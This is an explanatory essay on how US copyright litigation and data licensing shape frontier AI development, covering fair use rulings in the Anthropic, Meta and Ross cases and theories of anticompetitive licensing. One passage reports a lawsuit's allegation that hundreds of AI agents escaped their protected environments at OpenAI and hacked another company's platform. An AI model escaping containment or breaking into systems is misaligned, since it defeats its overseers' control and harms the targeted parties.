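# Copyright and data licensing as an unplanned form of frontier AI governance

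## How models are trained on other people's works, and what copyright controls

Copyright gives authors, and the people and companies who acquire the right from them, legal control over the copying of their works. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, learn from enormous collections of text, images, sound and code, much of which is under copyright. Developers have copied much of this material without asking, and dozens of lawsuits over the practice were pending in the United States by May 2025, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). Other copyright owners have sold licenses or posted notices asking developers not to use their works. These lawsuits, licenses and notices affect who can build advanced AI and what material they can use, although nobody designed them as AI policy.

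### Acquiring works, training on them, producing outputs

Building a model involves copying at three separate points, and a court may judge each one differently.

Developers first collect training material. They run crawlers, programs that visit web pages and save the contents, or download a collection that somebody else has already crawled. Common Crawl, a free archive of crawled pages, holds over 250 billion pages spanning 17 years. Scraped material made up 82 percent, by weight, of the training mix for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Developers also license archives from publishers and use what their customers type. Some have used shadow libraries, websites that hold pirated copies of whole books. One such collection, Books3, contained 196,640 books and was included in the Pile, a public dataset on which several developers trained language models.

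Books attract this effort because they are well edited, rich in facts and varied in subject. In 2022, Google researchers reported that one of their models had beaten GPT-3, a larger model, on several tests. They had trained their model on more than two billion documents, including four million books that made up about a fifth of the dataset by size.

Engineers then curate what they have collected by filtering out duplicates and junk, removing page elements such as "next" buttons and like counts (and sometimes the author's name and copyright notice), and merging many collections into one. Downloading the files, moving them to another disk, converting them to another format, and saving a filtered subset all make copies. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that these steps "clearly" involve the copyright owner's right of reproduction, and most commenters agreed or did not dispute this. Deleting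 the files later does not undo any infringement, and press reports suggest that major developers often keep them for future models.

Training makes a long series of small corrections to a model, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. Software feeds in a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) that might come next. The software then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. A sentence in *Pride and Prejudice* begins "There are few people in England", so training on it makes the model more likely to predict "people" after "There are few", while a different book makes "sights" more likely. Over a great many examples, the weights come to reflect general patterns of language. Later rounds of training turn the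 model into an assistant that follows instructions.

At this stage, engineers also copy the dataset onto fast storage, and the software copies batches of works into memory while it processes them. Whether the copies in memory legally count as copies depends partly on how long they last. In an earlier case about television recording, an appeals court decided that data held in a buffer for no more than 1.2 seconds did not count.

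It is harder to say whether the finished weights are themselves a copy of the training works. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, pointed out to the U.S. Copyright Office that the image generator Stable Diffusion takes up 4 gigabytes and its training images about 80,000 gigabytes, so it cannot contain them all. But the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" yields a nearly identical version of a portrait from the training data, so that portrait must be in the weights in some form. Both can be true, because a model may store a few works and not the rest. The Office thinks that copying the weights infringes only where the model has memorised substantial protected expression. This matters a good deal to developers who publish their weights, because everyone who downloads such a model would be making a further copy.

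Copyright issues also arise when a model produces outputs. Users have got models to produce near-exact film stills, protected characters and passages from news stories. Many products also look up documents while answering a question and pass them to the model with the user's prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This makes new copies of articles long after training has ended, which especially worries news publishers. Developers can add filters against infringing outputs. In a lawsuit brought by Concord Music Group, Anthropic agreed to a court order requiring it to maintain such filters, so copyright affected how a model behaves as well as what it is trained on.

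### Infringement and its price

US law gives a copyright owner the exclusive right to reproduce a work, distribute it, perform or display it in public, and prepare adaptations of it. Anyone who does one of these things without permission or a legal excuse infringes the copyright. To prove infringement, the owner must show a valid copyright and the copying of original elements of the work. Copyright doesn't cover facts or ideas, which is why developers stress that training extracts patterns and not expression. A licence is a permission, usually paid for, that protects the developer for the uses its terms cover.

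When a developer copies millions of novels, it is hard for any one novelist to prove what she lost. US law allows her to claim damages without that proof. Under the U.S. Code's *17 U.S.C. § 504. Remedies for infringement*, a copyright owner may choose statutory damages instead of actual losses and the infringer's profits. The court sets these damages between $750 and $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the owner proves that the infringement was wilful. According to the official notes in the U.S. Code, awards multiply with the number of works, not the number of copies, so a company that copies a thousand novels can owe a thousand awards, however many copies it makes of each.

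Damages counted per work add up quickly for a training dataset. Michael McLaughlin, a lawyer at Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, gave an example in a guest opinion for Bloomberg Government, *Copyright Law Set to Govern AI Under Trump’s Executive Order* (2026). Authors had sued Anthropic over pirated books on behalf of a class that he puts at 482,460 copyright holders. Assuming one work each, the company faced between $360 million and $72 billion in damages, and it settled for $1.5 billion.

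The top of that range overstates the usual risk. Sprigman (2024) collected awards and found that the most common was $750 per work and that more than half came to less than $6,000, though nearly a fifth exceeded $30,000. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration as prerequisite to certain remedies for infringement*, an owner can generally claim statutory damages only if the work was registered before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Few people register a blog post or a holiday photograph, so a large part of the scraped web probably carries no risk of statutory damages. The risk is also largely confined to the United States. The legal scholars Samuelson and Wheatland called the country "an outlier" for letting owners choose statutory damages, and noted that the law gives courts little guidance on where in the range to set an award.

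### The four fair use factors

A developer's main defence is fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission. The developer has to prove it. Judges weigh four factors together, and no fixed percentage of a work is safe to copy. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Fair Use Index* gives a plain account of them, which everyday examples can fill out:

1. The purpose and character of the use. A reviewer who quotes a stanza in order to criticise it has a better defence than a website that posts the stanza for readers to enjoy. Courts call a use "transformative" if it adds something new, with a further purpose, and does not substitute for the original.
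2. The nature of the work. Copying from a technical article is easier to defend than copying from a novel, because copyright exists to encourage creative expression.
3. The amount used. A teacher who hands out one page of a long history is safer than one who hands out the whole book. Courts have nevertheless excused the copying of entire works at times, and have condemned the copying of a short passage that was the "heart" of a work.
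4. The effect on the market for the work, or market effect. If students download a free scan of a textbook and stop buying it, the scan has displaced sales. Courts may also count harm to a licensing market, meaning an existing or likely trade in permissions.

The second and third fair use factors weigh against training on novels, since developers copy creative works whole. Most of the argument is therefore about the first and fourth. The Supreme Court has also held that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another, so a judge can find the training fair and still rule against how the developer got the books, as one did in Anthropic's case.

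### Why this is governance, and why nobody planned it

Frontier AI governance covers any rule or pressure, deliberate or not, that changes who can build frontier models, with what materials and on what conditions.

Measures designed to govern frontier AI are based on danger or a proxy for it. In a safety policy, a developer names hazardous abilities, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and commits to testing for them and having certain safeguards in place before going further. A compute threshold uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy for capability and places extra duties on models above it; the European Union's AI Act of 2024 set one at 10^25 operations. Companies write their own safety policies and can rewrite them, and compute is a crude measure of capability, but under both approaches the duties are meant to grow with the hazard.

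Copyright law does not generally consider how dangerous a model is. A model trained entirely on licensed virology journals could be lawful even if it is dangerous. Training on pirated poems could be unlawful even if the resulting model is harmless and only writes greeting-card verse. The law protects the author's interest, and a payment that satisfies the author settles the claim whatever the model can do. Judges have a little room to consider danger, because the four fair use factors are not an exhaustive list, but none of the four concerns weapons or loss of control.

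Private parties also enforce copyright. The owners of rights in 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley are seeking nearly $50 million from Anthropic, according to Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says*. A group of writers, at least one of whom had opted out of the Anthropic settlement, brought their own suit against six AI companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers*. Each claimant decides separately whether to sue, settle or sell a licence, and none has any duty to consider how those decisions together affect frontier AI.

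Litigants can also deliberately use an older law against frontier AI. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco under California's law against unfair business practices. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), opens with a July incident in which, the plaintiffs allege, hundreds of AI agents escaped their protected environments at OpenAI and hacked into another company's platform. The plaintiffs then quote the companies' executives on the risk of catastrophe. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new models. No court had ruled on the claims when Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google,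 Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) was published on November 13.

State governments have tried something similar. Florida, which had sued OpenAI in June, asked the judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). After that filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards. By contrast, AI users in Florida and California have brought an antitrust claim against four developers for publicly agreeing to slow down, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

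The nonprofits have chosen a law that lets them argue about danger, but they must persuade a court that general words such as "unfair" cover building an AI model. A novelist with a registered copyright has a much easier case to start, because the statute is detailed and sets damages for each work, but can complain only about copying.

McLaughlin bases his larger argument for Bloomberg Government on these existing legal tools. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on a national AI framework. It created a Justice Department task force on AI litigation, told the Commerce Department to identify conflicting state laws, and made some federal funding depend on states' compliance. McLaughlin expects disputes to move to federal courts as state rules fall away. Federal courts already hear copyright cases, which allow class actions, liability without intent, and damages without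 proof of harm. He concludes that copyright will become "the dominant regulator of AI" and that developers will have to prove they acquired their data lawfully.

McLaughlin is persuasive about how copyright works as governance, but less so about the lack of other regulation. States have kept legislating despite federal pressure. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued Colorado over its AI law, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The firm's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity and Reactions from the Trump Administration* covers several state measures, including an act protecting whistleblowers who work on frontier models, which Connecticut's governor signed in May 2026. McLaughlin also treats it as settled that fair use fails wherever the copies were pirated, though not all judges have agreed. His term "dominant" describes legal exposure, and copyright could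 be the most expensive law a developer faces without affecting how dangerous its models are.

So it matters whether the expense of copyright keeps anyone from training a frontier model, and if so, whether it stops the largest developers or their smaller rivals. It also matters whether copyright improves safety, either because fewer companies train such models or because lawsuits uncover records of their training data.

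## What US courts have decided about training

Federal judges have ruled on fair use in three closely watched disputes over AI training. All three rulings came on summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a question without a trial if the important facts are not in dispute. In June 2025, two district judges in San Francisco decided mainly for the developers, two days apart and for conflicting reasons. In September 2026, an appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against a developer, but its product was a legal search engine, which is very different from a frontier model. A far larger case against OpenAI and Microsoft awaits a decision in New York.

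### Bartz v. Anthropic: lawful training, unlawful library

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction writers sued Anthropic in 2024. In 2021 and 2022, the company's staff had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate collections, including Books3. The company then bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept the files from both sources in a central library, and engineers selected books from it for training.

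Judge William Alsup treated the training, the scanning and the pirated library as separate uses. He found the training "exceedingly transformative" and compared the model to a reader who learns from books and then writes something different. The authors had not claimed that Claude, Anthropic's model, gave its users copies or close imitations of their books. Anthropic used software to filter the model's output, and Alsup noted that the case would have been different if infringing text had reached users.

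The authors argued that training harmed their market in two ways. The first was that it would lead to a flood of competing books. Alsup answered that this was no different from complaining about teaching schoolchildren to write. The second was that Anthropic had deprived them of fees for training licences. Alsup accepted that a market for these licences might develop, but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to it.

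Alsup ruled that the scanning was fair use on narrower grounds. Anthropic had bought each printed book, replaced it with one digital file, destroyed the original and kept the file within the company. The scanning put the books in a more convenient format without increasing the number of copies.

Alsup found no such justification for the pirated library. Anthropic had taken books it could have bought and meant to keep them indefinitely, including those it had decided never to train on. Each download displaced a sale. He doubted that any company could justify taking books from a pirate site when it could have obtained them lawfully, even if it later put them to a fair use. Buying a copy afterwards would not undo the infringement, though it might reduce the damages.

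That left a trial on the pirated copies. In July 2025 Alsup allowed the authors to sue on behalf of a class, and within weeks Anthropic agreed to its $1.5 billion settlement. The court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to destroy any model. The authors gave up only claims about past conduct, so the settlement does not license future training. No appeals court reviewed Alsup's reasoning because the case settled, and a district judge's opinion does not bind other judges.

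### Kadrey v. Meta: a thin record and a new theory of harm

Thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta over its Llama models. Meta had talked to publishers about licences, then abandoned licensing and downloaded the books from shadow libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but used most of his opinion to explain how authors could win a similar case.

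Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training is highly transformative, but he put more weight on market effect. On that point, the authors had relied on two arguments that he called "clear losers". The first was that Llama could reproduce pieces of their books, but Meta's tests showed that it would not produce more than 50 words from any of them, even when the testers tried to force it to. The second was that Meta's copying had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria thought this was circular, because an author loses a fee for training only if the law already gives her the right to charge one, and whether it does is the question in a fair use case.

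The argument Chhabria thought could succeed is now known as market dilution. Suppose a company trains a model on thousands of romance novels, and people use it to produce millions more. None of the new books contains a sentence from an old one, so none infringes. But readers can now get a light romance for almost nothing, and human novelists sell fewer books. Chhabria would count those lost sales against the developer under the fourth factor. He expected the effect to vary with the work. It might barely affect famous authors but prevent beginners from ever finding readers. He also rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren, because no pupil can produce countless competing books in a fraction of the usual time.

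The U.S. Copyright Office had endorsed a similar theory a month earlier, while admitting that it was "uncharted territory". The main objection is that copyright has always allowed competition from works that don't copy protected expression. A crime writer can study Agatha Christie and outsell her without owing her anything, and on this view a model's output should be treated the same way. Chhabria's answer relies on the wording of the fourth factor, which concerns how the copying affects the market for the work. A developer copies the whole book to build the model, while a writer can learn from Christie without copying her books.

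Dilution would also be hard to prove. An author needs evidence that training on books like hers made the model better at producing substitutes, and that those substitutes took sales from her. Showing that many machine-written books exist is not enough. A model trained only on out-of-copyright novels might also write passable romances, in which case the copying would explain only part of the loss.

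The thirteen authors had barely raised dilution and offered no evidence of it, while Meta's expert found no effect on their sales. Chhabria had to rule for Meta on that record, but he stressed that the ruling settled little. It bound only the thirteen authors because the case was not a class action. He wrote that training on protected works without permission will be illegal in "many circumstances", and that these plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments.

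The two judges also disagreed about piracy. Alsup judged Anthropic's downloading separately from its training. Chhabria thought a download has to be judged by its final purpose, and since Meta's purpose was to train a model, its use of shadow libraries did not by itself rule out fair use. That use could still count against a developer, for instance if the downloading had helped sustain the libraries, but the plaintiffs had no evidence of that. He postponed ruling on a claim that Meta had shared pieces of the books with other users while downloading them, as file-sharing software commonly does.

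Meta had warned that a loss would halt development of the technology. Chhabria called that suggestion "ridiculous". He reasoned that developers expected to earn billions or even trillions of dollars from these models, and that if they needed the books as badly as they said, they would find a way to pay for them.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross: an "ordinary copyright case"

The third dispute is the oldest and involves the simplest technology. Ross Intelligence, which grew out of a student project at the University of Toronto, built a search tool for lawyers. They could ask a question in plain language and get back passages from about ten million court opinions, which nobody owns. Ross competed with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Westlaw's editors summarize each important point of law in an opinion in a headnote, which is limited to 800 characters where possible and links to the passage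 it describes.

To get training examples for its system, Ross hired a company called LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" answer was usually the passage to which Westlaw had linked the headnote. Ross therefore benefited from both the wording of Westlaw's editors and their judgment about which passage answers which question.

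Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, at first left fair use for a jury, but he later changed his mind and ruled that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and had no fair use defence (Bibas, 2025). Both sides asked for an immediate appeal. The Third Circuit affirmed Thomson Reuters' win in the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use (Law360, *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*).

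The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld the decision on September 29, 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case", although Ross had presented it as one about the future of AI legal technology. The judges had to decide whether the headnotes were original enough to protect and whether Ross's use of them was fair. Courts have answered both questions about many earlier technologies.

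The court decided the second question on the basis of competition. Ross advertised its service against Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped it would serve as a substitute, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters had also used the headnotes to train its own AI search function. MLex reported that Montgomery-Reeves had already said at the June hearing that Ross "aimed to serve as a commercial substitute for Westlaw".

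Ross replied that it used the headnotes in training but showed its customers only public court opinions. The court accepted that this was "arguably" a slight difference in use, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). But it regarded training as a step toward a product that, like Westlaw, helped people find relevant law. It therefore called the use "minimally transformative" at best.

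Ross also relied on older cases that had excused copying by technology companies. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the court distinguished them. Google had scanned whole libraries to build a search tool that could send readers to buy the books, whereas Ross wanted lawyers to leave Westlaw. Software companies had copied code because they needed to make programs work together. Ross could have written its questions from the free opinions, but it used headnotes because that was quicker, and the court wrote that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

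Only one of the remaining factors, the nature of the work, favoured Ross, and only slightly, because headnotes are largely factual. Ross pointed out that it had taken just 0.08 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The court answered that each headnote is a complete work and that Ross had not needed any of them. Ross also argued that its copying widened access to the law and that a defeat would stall AI development, much as Meta had argued in San Francisco, but it still lost.

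Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's system was not generative and only returned passages that judges had already written. Before the hearing, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) listed three ways Ross's tool differed from the models made by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. It did not generate text, it relied on legal summaries with little creativity in them, and it competed more directly with its source. The first and third differences hurt Ross and so favor frontier developers, but the second helps the authors who are suing them, since novels get stronger protection than headnotes.

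### Whether Ross turned on a licensing market

Mills reports that the Third Circuit held that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging, though other accounts differ. Publishers now sell training licences to many AI companies, so such a rule would reach far beyond legal search and matter a good deal to frontier developers.

In the trial court, Judge Bibas counted harm to a market for AI training data, and thought it irrelevant whether Thomson Reuters had used the headnotes to train its own tools. He wrote that the effect on such a potential market "is enough", as quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). On appeal, Thomson Reuters cited as evidence of this market that Ross had asked for a licence, been refused, and then paid a third party, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*.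 Ross responded that nobody else had ever used headnotes for AI, so there was no market to harm.

But Montgomery-Reeves did not mention licences when she stated the court's holding. She wrote that the headnotes show a creative spark and that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor by using them for a highly similar purpose". Brinsa reports that Thomson Reuters won the fourth factor because Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's market. The court may have seen lost licence fees as a further harm, and it affirmed a decision in which Bibas had counted them. But an appeals court can affirm a result without adopting every reason for it. A finding that one company copied a rival in order to replace it is also much narrower than the rule Mills describes. On this evidence, the decision is weak authority for the idea that a licensing market defeats fair use.

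### Two readings of Ross

In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, thinks that the ruling still threatens frontier developers. The court's treatment of purpose best supports his view. Developers usually defend training as a kind of analysis. Ross could say the same of its use of the headnotes, but the court focused on the purpose of the finished product. If other judges do the same, calling a use "training" will not be enough to make it transformative.

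How far the Ross decision extends depends on the product. Ross sold a service with one purpose. People use a frontier model to write code, plan holidays and draft letters, and very little of that resembles the purpose of a novel in its training data. The overlap is much greater when a chatbot uses newspaper material to answer a question about this morning's news. A judge who followed the Ross decision could find that the same model competes with some of its sources and not with others.

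Authors Alliance, a group that supports authors who want their work to circulate widely, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court did "a disservice to fair use" and misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect a statement if the idea behind it can be put in only a few ways, because protecting the words would give someone control of the idea. Merger plausibly applies to headnotes because an editor has to state a judge's point accurately and briefly, and Thomson Reuters tells its editors to stay close to the judge's own language.

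The court answered that editors still choose which point to summarise, which facts to include and how to phrase the summary. It left open whether a headnote that copies a judge word for word would qualify for protection, since none of the 2,243 at issue was a verbatim copy. The ruling on merger could matter as much to frontier developers as the ruling on fair use. Much useful training data is short factual writing, such as product manuals, abstracts and encyclopedia entries. If courts apply merger narrowly, more of that material is protected, and a developer has to depend on fair use to copy it.

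The two groups do agree that the opinion will influence cases about generative AI. Copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reach almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, even though the judges explicitly said their case did not involve generative AI.

### The OpenAI litigation in New York

The next test is likely to be the consolidated litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft. The New York Times sued in December 2023, other news publishers and groups of authors followed, and in April 2025 a judicial panel assigned the suits to one Manhattan judge, Sidney Stein. Publishers now assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If all those works qualified for statutory damages, the minimum award would be $8.1 billion.

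Both sides have now presented their arguments on summary judgment. Microsoft told the court in September 2026 that using books and articles to train the model behind its Copilot assistant is fair use (Law360, *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*). The publishers responded in October that the companies imagine a world in which they can freely copy entire articles (Law360, *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*). In their complaint, the Times's lawyers had also alleged that ChatGPT reproduced articles almost word for word and answered questions that would otherwise have sent readers to the newspaper. OpenAI has called such reproduction a rare bug.

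On October 30, OpenAI published excerpts from 20 outside briefs supporting fair use. In one, a technology trade association called training "among the most clearly transformative uses" that a court has had to evaluate, because developers analyse the works and do not consume or distribute them. Several of the briefs argue against the market dilution theory. OpenAI chose the excerpts and included none from the publishers' supporters, so the number of briefs is a poor guide to the balance of opinion. The Justice Department has also sided with the developers, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

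A brief from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither side. Rijo reports that the foundation thinks training ChatGPT's models is probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers probably isn't. If Stein agreed, OpenAI could keep its models but would have to change that feature or get licenses for it.

The New York case could still go further than the earlier ones. The publishers have better evidence of direct competition than the novelists had, because a chatbot's summary of a news story can replace a visit to the newspaper's site. The law on licensing is also better for them than it was for the authors in San Francisco. In 1994 the appeals court that covers New York ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles. The court counted the publishers' lost licence fees as market harm because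 a convenient way to buy permission already existed. The news publishers can make the same argument by citing their own licence deals with AI companies. OpenAI can respond that Texaco's scientists photocopied articles to read them, which is what the journals were for. Stein does not have to follow Alsup, Chhabria or the Third Circuit, and his ruling was still pending in November 2026.

### What the rulings control so far

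These decisions have affected how developers acquire data more than whether they can train on it. Anthropic paid for having downloaded pirated books, and Alsup would have let it train on the same titles if it had bought them. In Ross, according to Brinsa, people at the company had tried to get into Westlaw with a law firm investor's login and with a student account, and the court said this counted against the company to whatever extent good faith still matters. A developer can avoid most of this trouble by buying books and scanning them, though an author earns nothing from a second-hand copy.

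Judges have also cared whether the product competes with the works it was trained on. Ross lost because its product did compete, and Meta won because the thirteen authors who sued it failed to show that its model would. The judges in the two San Francisco cases did not order either developer to stop training or to delete a model.

The market dilution theory could change this. If judges accept it and authors bring good evidence, competition could extend beyond rival search engines and copied articles to any general-purpose model whose output is good enough to take work from the people whose writing it was trained on. Filtering the model's output would be no defence, because the competing works need not copy anything. The developer would have to pay for the data or leave it out. However, the theory has not yet won a case, and Chhabria expected that developers would pay.

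Courts also work slowly compared with AI development. Anthropic downloaded its first pirated books in 2021 and settled in 2025, by which time it had released several generations of models. A lawsuit can harm a company with less money much sooner. Ross shut down its platform in 2021 because of the cost of defending itself, five years before the appeals court ruled against it.

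## The case that paying for data leaves training to the richest firms

If developers have to pay for training data, or pay lawyers to defend copying it, the richest will cope best. Copyright could then protect the leading developers from new rivals, even though many of the people suing want to hold those leaders to account. Some scholars suspect that the leaders know this and buy licences partly for that reason. Others think small companies have little to fear, because nobody gains much by suing them.

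### Why a developer might buy licences it doesn't need

Developers such as OpenAI argue in court that training is fair use and needs no licence. Yet they keep buying licences, often from owners who have never sued them. In 2025, for example, Amazon agreed to pay The New York Times for its content. These deals appear to weaken the developers' own defence. A court weighing market effect may count lost licence fees as harm if a market for such licences exists or is developing, and each new deal makes that market easier to prove.

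Two law professors, Lemley and Noti-Victor (2025), in *Anticompetitive Acquiescence*, offer an explanation. A company may accept a cost it could have avoided if the same cost will hurt its rivals more. Applied to training data, the theory runs as follows:

1. A developer trains its early models on works that it copied without paying.
2. Once it is rich, it buys licences from some owners, although a court might have let it use their works for free.
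3. Other owners cite those deals in court as proof of a licensing market.
4. Judges count the lost fees as market harm, and fair use shrinks for everyone.
5. A new company must now pay for its data from the start, or copy it and go to court with a weaker defence than the first developer had.

Suppose a licence for a set of news archives costs $50 million a year. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.25% of that revenue on the licence, while a start-up that had raised $100 million would spend half its money in the first year. The large developer would rather pay nothing, but it might accept the fee if the fee led the start-up to give up.

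Lemley and Noti-Victor doubt that courts could even things out by making the large developer pay for its past training too. By the time it has to pay, the incumbent has the income to do so, and it can keep selling its existing models in the meantime.

A simpler explanation is that cautious companies buy licences to avoid lawsuits. Lemley and Noti-Victor accept that this is part of the reason. They don't think it's the only one, because the same companies are still fighting dozens of suits with far more money at stake, and the licences cover only a small part of the data a model needs. But a licence can also provide access that fair use doesn't, such as a feed of new articles or paywalled files, which makes the deals less puzzling.

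The two professors don't claim to know anyone's motives. They concede that a developer may welcome the harm to its rivals as a bonus from a deal it would have made anyway. The later entrant faces the same costs either way, so the theory matters even if no executive planned the harm.

### Music streaming, Google Books and internet radio

Lemley and Noti-Victor support their theory with cases from other industries, including music streaming. A streaming service clearly owes songwriters a royalty for performing their songs in public, as a radio station does. It was much less clear that the service also owed a royalty for reproducing the songs, since the copies on servers and listeners' devices were incidental. The services agreed to pay both. Spotify briefly disputed the reproduction royalty in 2017, which infuriated much of the music industry, and then dropped the argument. In 2018 Congress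 wrote the double payment into law.

Few new streaming services have succeeded in the past decade, and Lemley and Noti-Victor think this is probably not a coincidence. They say they can't tell whether the double payment raised total royalties, but it did add paperwork and legal risk. Even without it, a new service would have struggled against Apple, Amazon and Google, which can afford to run music services at a loss.

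The Google Books case was closer to the situation of AI developers. Google had scanned copyrighted books for its search tool, and the copyright owners sued. They agreed on a settlement in which Google would pay for the scanned books and share future revenue through a registry. In return, Google could have sold e-books and shown the public up to a fifth of each book. A judge rejected the settlement in 2011, mainly because so many people objected to it and because parts of it would have bypassed Congress. The case continued, and in 2015 an appeals court held that the scanning was fair use, a ruling that AI developers now rely on heavily.

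Under the settlement, a rival book search company would have had no fair use ruling to cite, and publishers could have pointed to Google's payments as the going rate. Lemley, then Google's lawyer, argued for the settlement. He and Noti-Victor also acknowledge that the fair use ruling did less for competition than expected, because Google still dominates search. Free use of data removed only one of the barriers to entry.

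The best evidence of intent comes from internet radio. In the early 2000s a government panel had to set the royalty that webcasters would pay record companies under a compulsory licence, a permission that the law grants to everyone at a set price. The panel was supposed to choose the price a willing buyer and seller would agree on, and it relied on a single deal between Yahoo and the record labels' trade association. Mark Cuban, who had worked on the deal at Yahoo, later said it was "designed so that there would be less competition". He explained that small webcasters could survive only by paying a percentage of their revenue, and that the deal ruled this out. The resulting rate was so unworkable for small webcasters that Congress suspended it in 2002.

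A large company has used a private deal to burden smaller ones, according to someone who helped write the deal. The panel turned Yahoo's price into a rate that every webcaster automatically owed. An AI licence has a less direct effect, because it is only evidence in a lawsuit that somebody has to bring, and a judge has to decide how much it proves.

### The circularity objection

Step four of the theory depends on judges treating lost licence fees as market harm. Many scholars, including Lemley, call that reasoning circular, as did Judge Chhabria in the case against Meta. The owner is entitled to a fee only if the use was not fair, so a court that relies on the lost fee to decide whether the use was fair has assumed the answer.

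Suppose a songwriter starts selling licences for parodies and a few nervous comedians buy them. If those payments count as a market, the next comedian's parody is less likely to count as fair use, although the joke and its effect on sales of the song are the same as before. Over time, fair use would cover only uses that are too awkward to license. The federal appeals court in New York has at times accepted this objection, saying that an owner can't shut others out of parody, news reporting or other transformative uses merely "by developing or licensing a market" for them.

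The opposing argument is reasonable, since some publishers depend on licence income. If most companies pay for archives and one copies them for free, the owner loses a fee. A court that ignored the loss would reward the company that refused to pay. The New York court accepted a similar argument in the Texaco case, which concerned photocopied journal articles. But the argument depends on payments reflecting what permission to train is worth, and a fee that a developer pays to head off a lawsuit or burden a rival is a poor measure of that.

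Lemley and Noti-Victor suggest that developers have won so far partly because no licensing market existed when the lawsuits began. The two San Francisco rulings don't really support this, because both judges refused to count lost training fees as market harm. If other judges do the same, developers can sign licensing deals without weakening anyone's fair use defence.

The trial judge in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* was more receptive to the idea of a training market. According to Sag (2025), the judge counted harm to such a market and gave market effect substantial weight. On appeal, Ross argued that it would be circular to find harm to a training market that Thomson Reuters had itself created, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Thomson Reuters replied that its market included its own AI training as well as licences it might sell to others.

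Mills quotes the appeals court as writing that the market for licensing headnotes to train AI "is rapidly developing", and reports that the court said a lack of licences to outsiders did not disprove the market. The article needs some caution, since it wrongly states that the same court upheld the ruling on Anthropic's pirated books. If the quotation is accurate, small developers have more to worry about than Lemley and Noti-Victor suggest, because Thomson Reuters could point to its own use of the headnotes as evidence of a market, even if no large AI company had bought a licence.

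### What Lemley and Noti-Victor would change

Lemley and Noti-Victor want judges to consider how settlements affect companies outside the case. A judge who saw a risk to competition could invite comments from those companies before approving the deal. This would extend the review judges already give class action settlements for fairness to absent class members.

But most training licences never come before a judge. The professors want courts to give these deals little weight when the use is highly transformative, as the New York appeals court did for Google Books. Their full article also proposes more openness about settlement terms, safeguards for regulators and a ban on the worst kinds of agreement.

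Giving the licences little weight would spare judges from guessing why a developer signed. It would also hurt owners who have built an honest trade in training data, because their sales would do little to help them in court. How fair that is depends on whether training is transformative, which courts have not settled.

Lemley has a professional interest in the answer because he represents Anthropic and Stability AI in pending cases and has represented Meta in others. The theory is unflattering to large developers, but the proposed remedy would help them win. Noti-Victor reports no conflicts.

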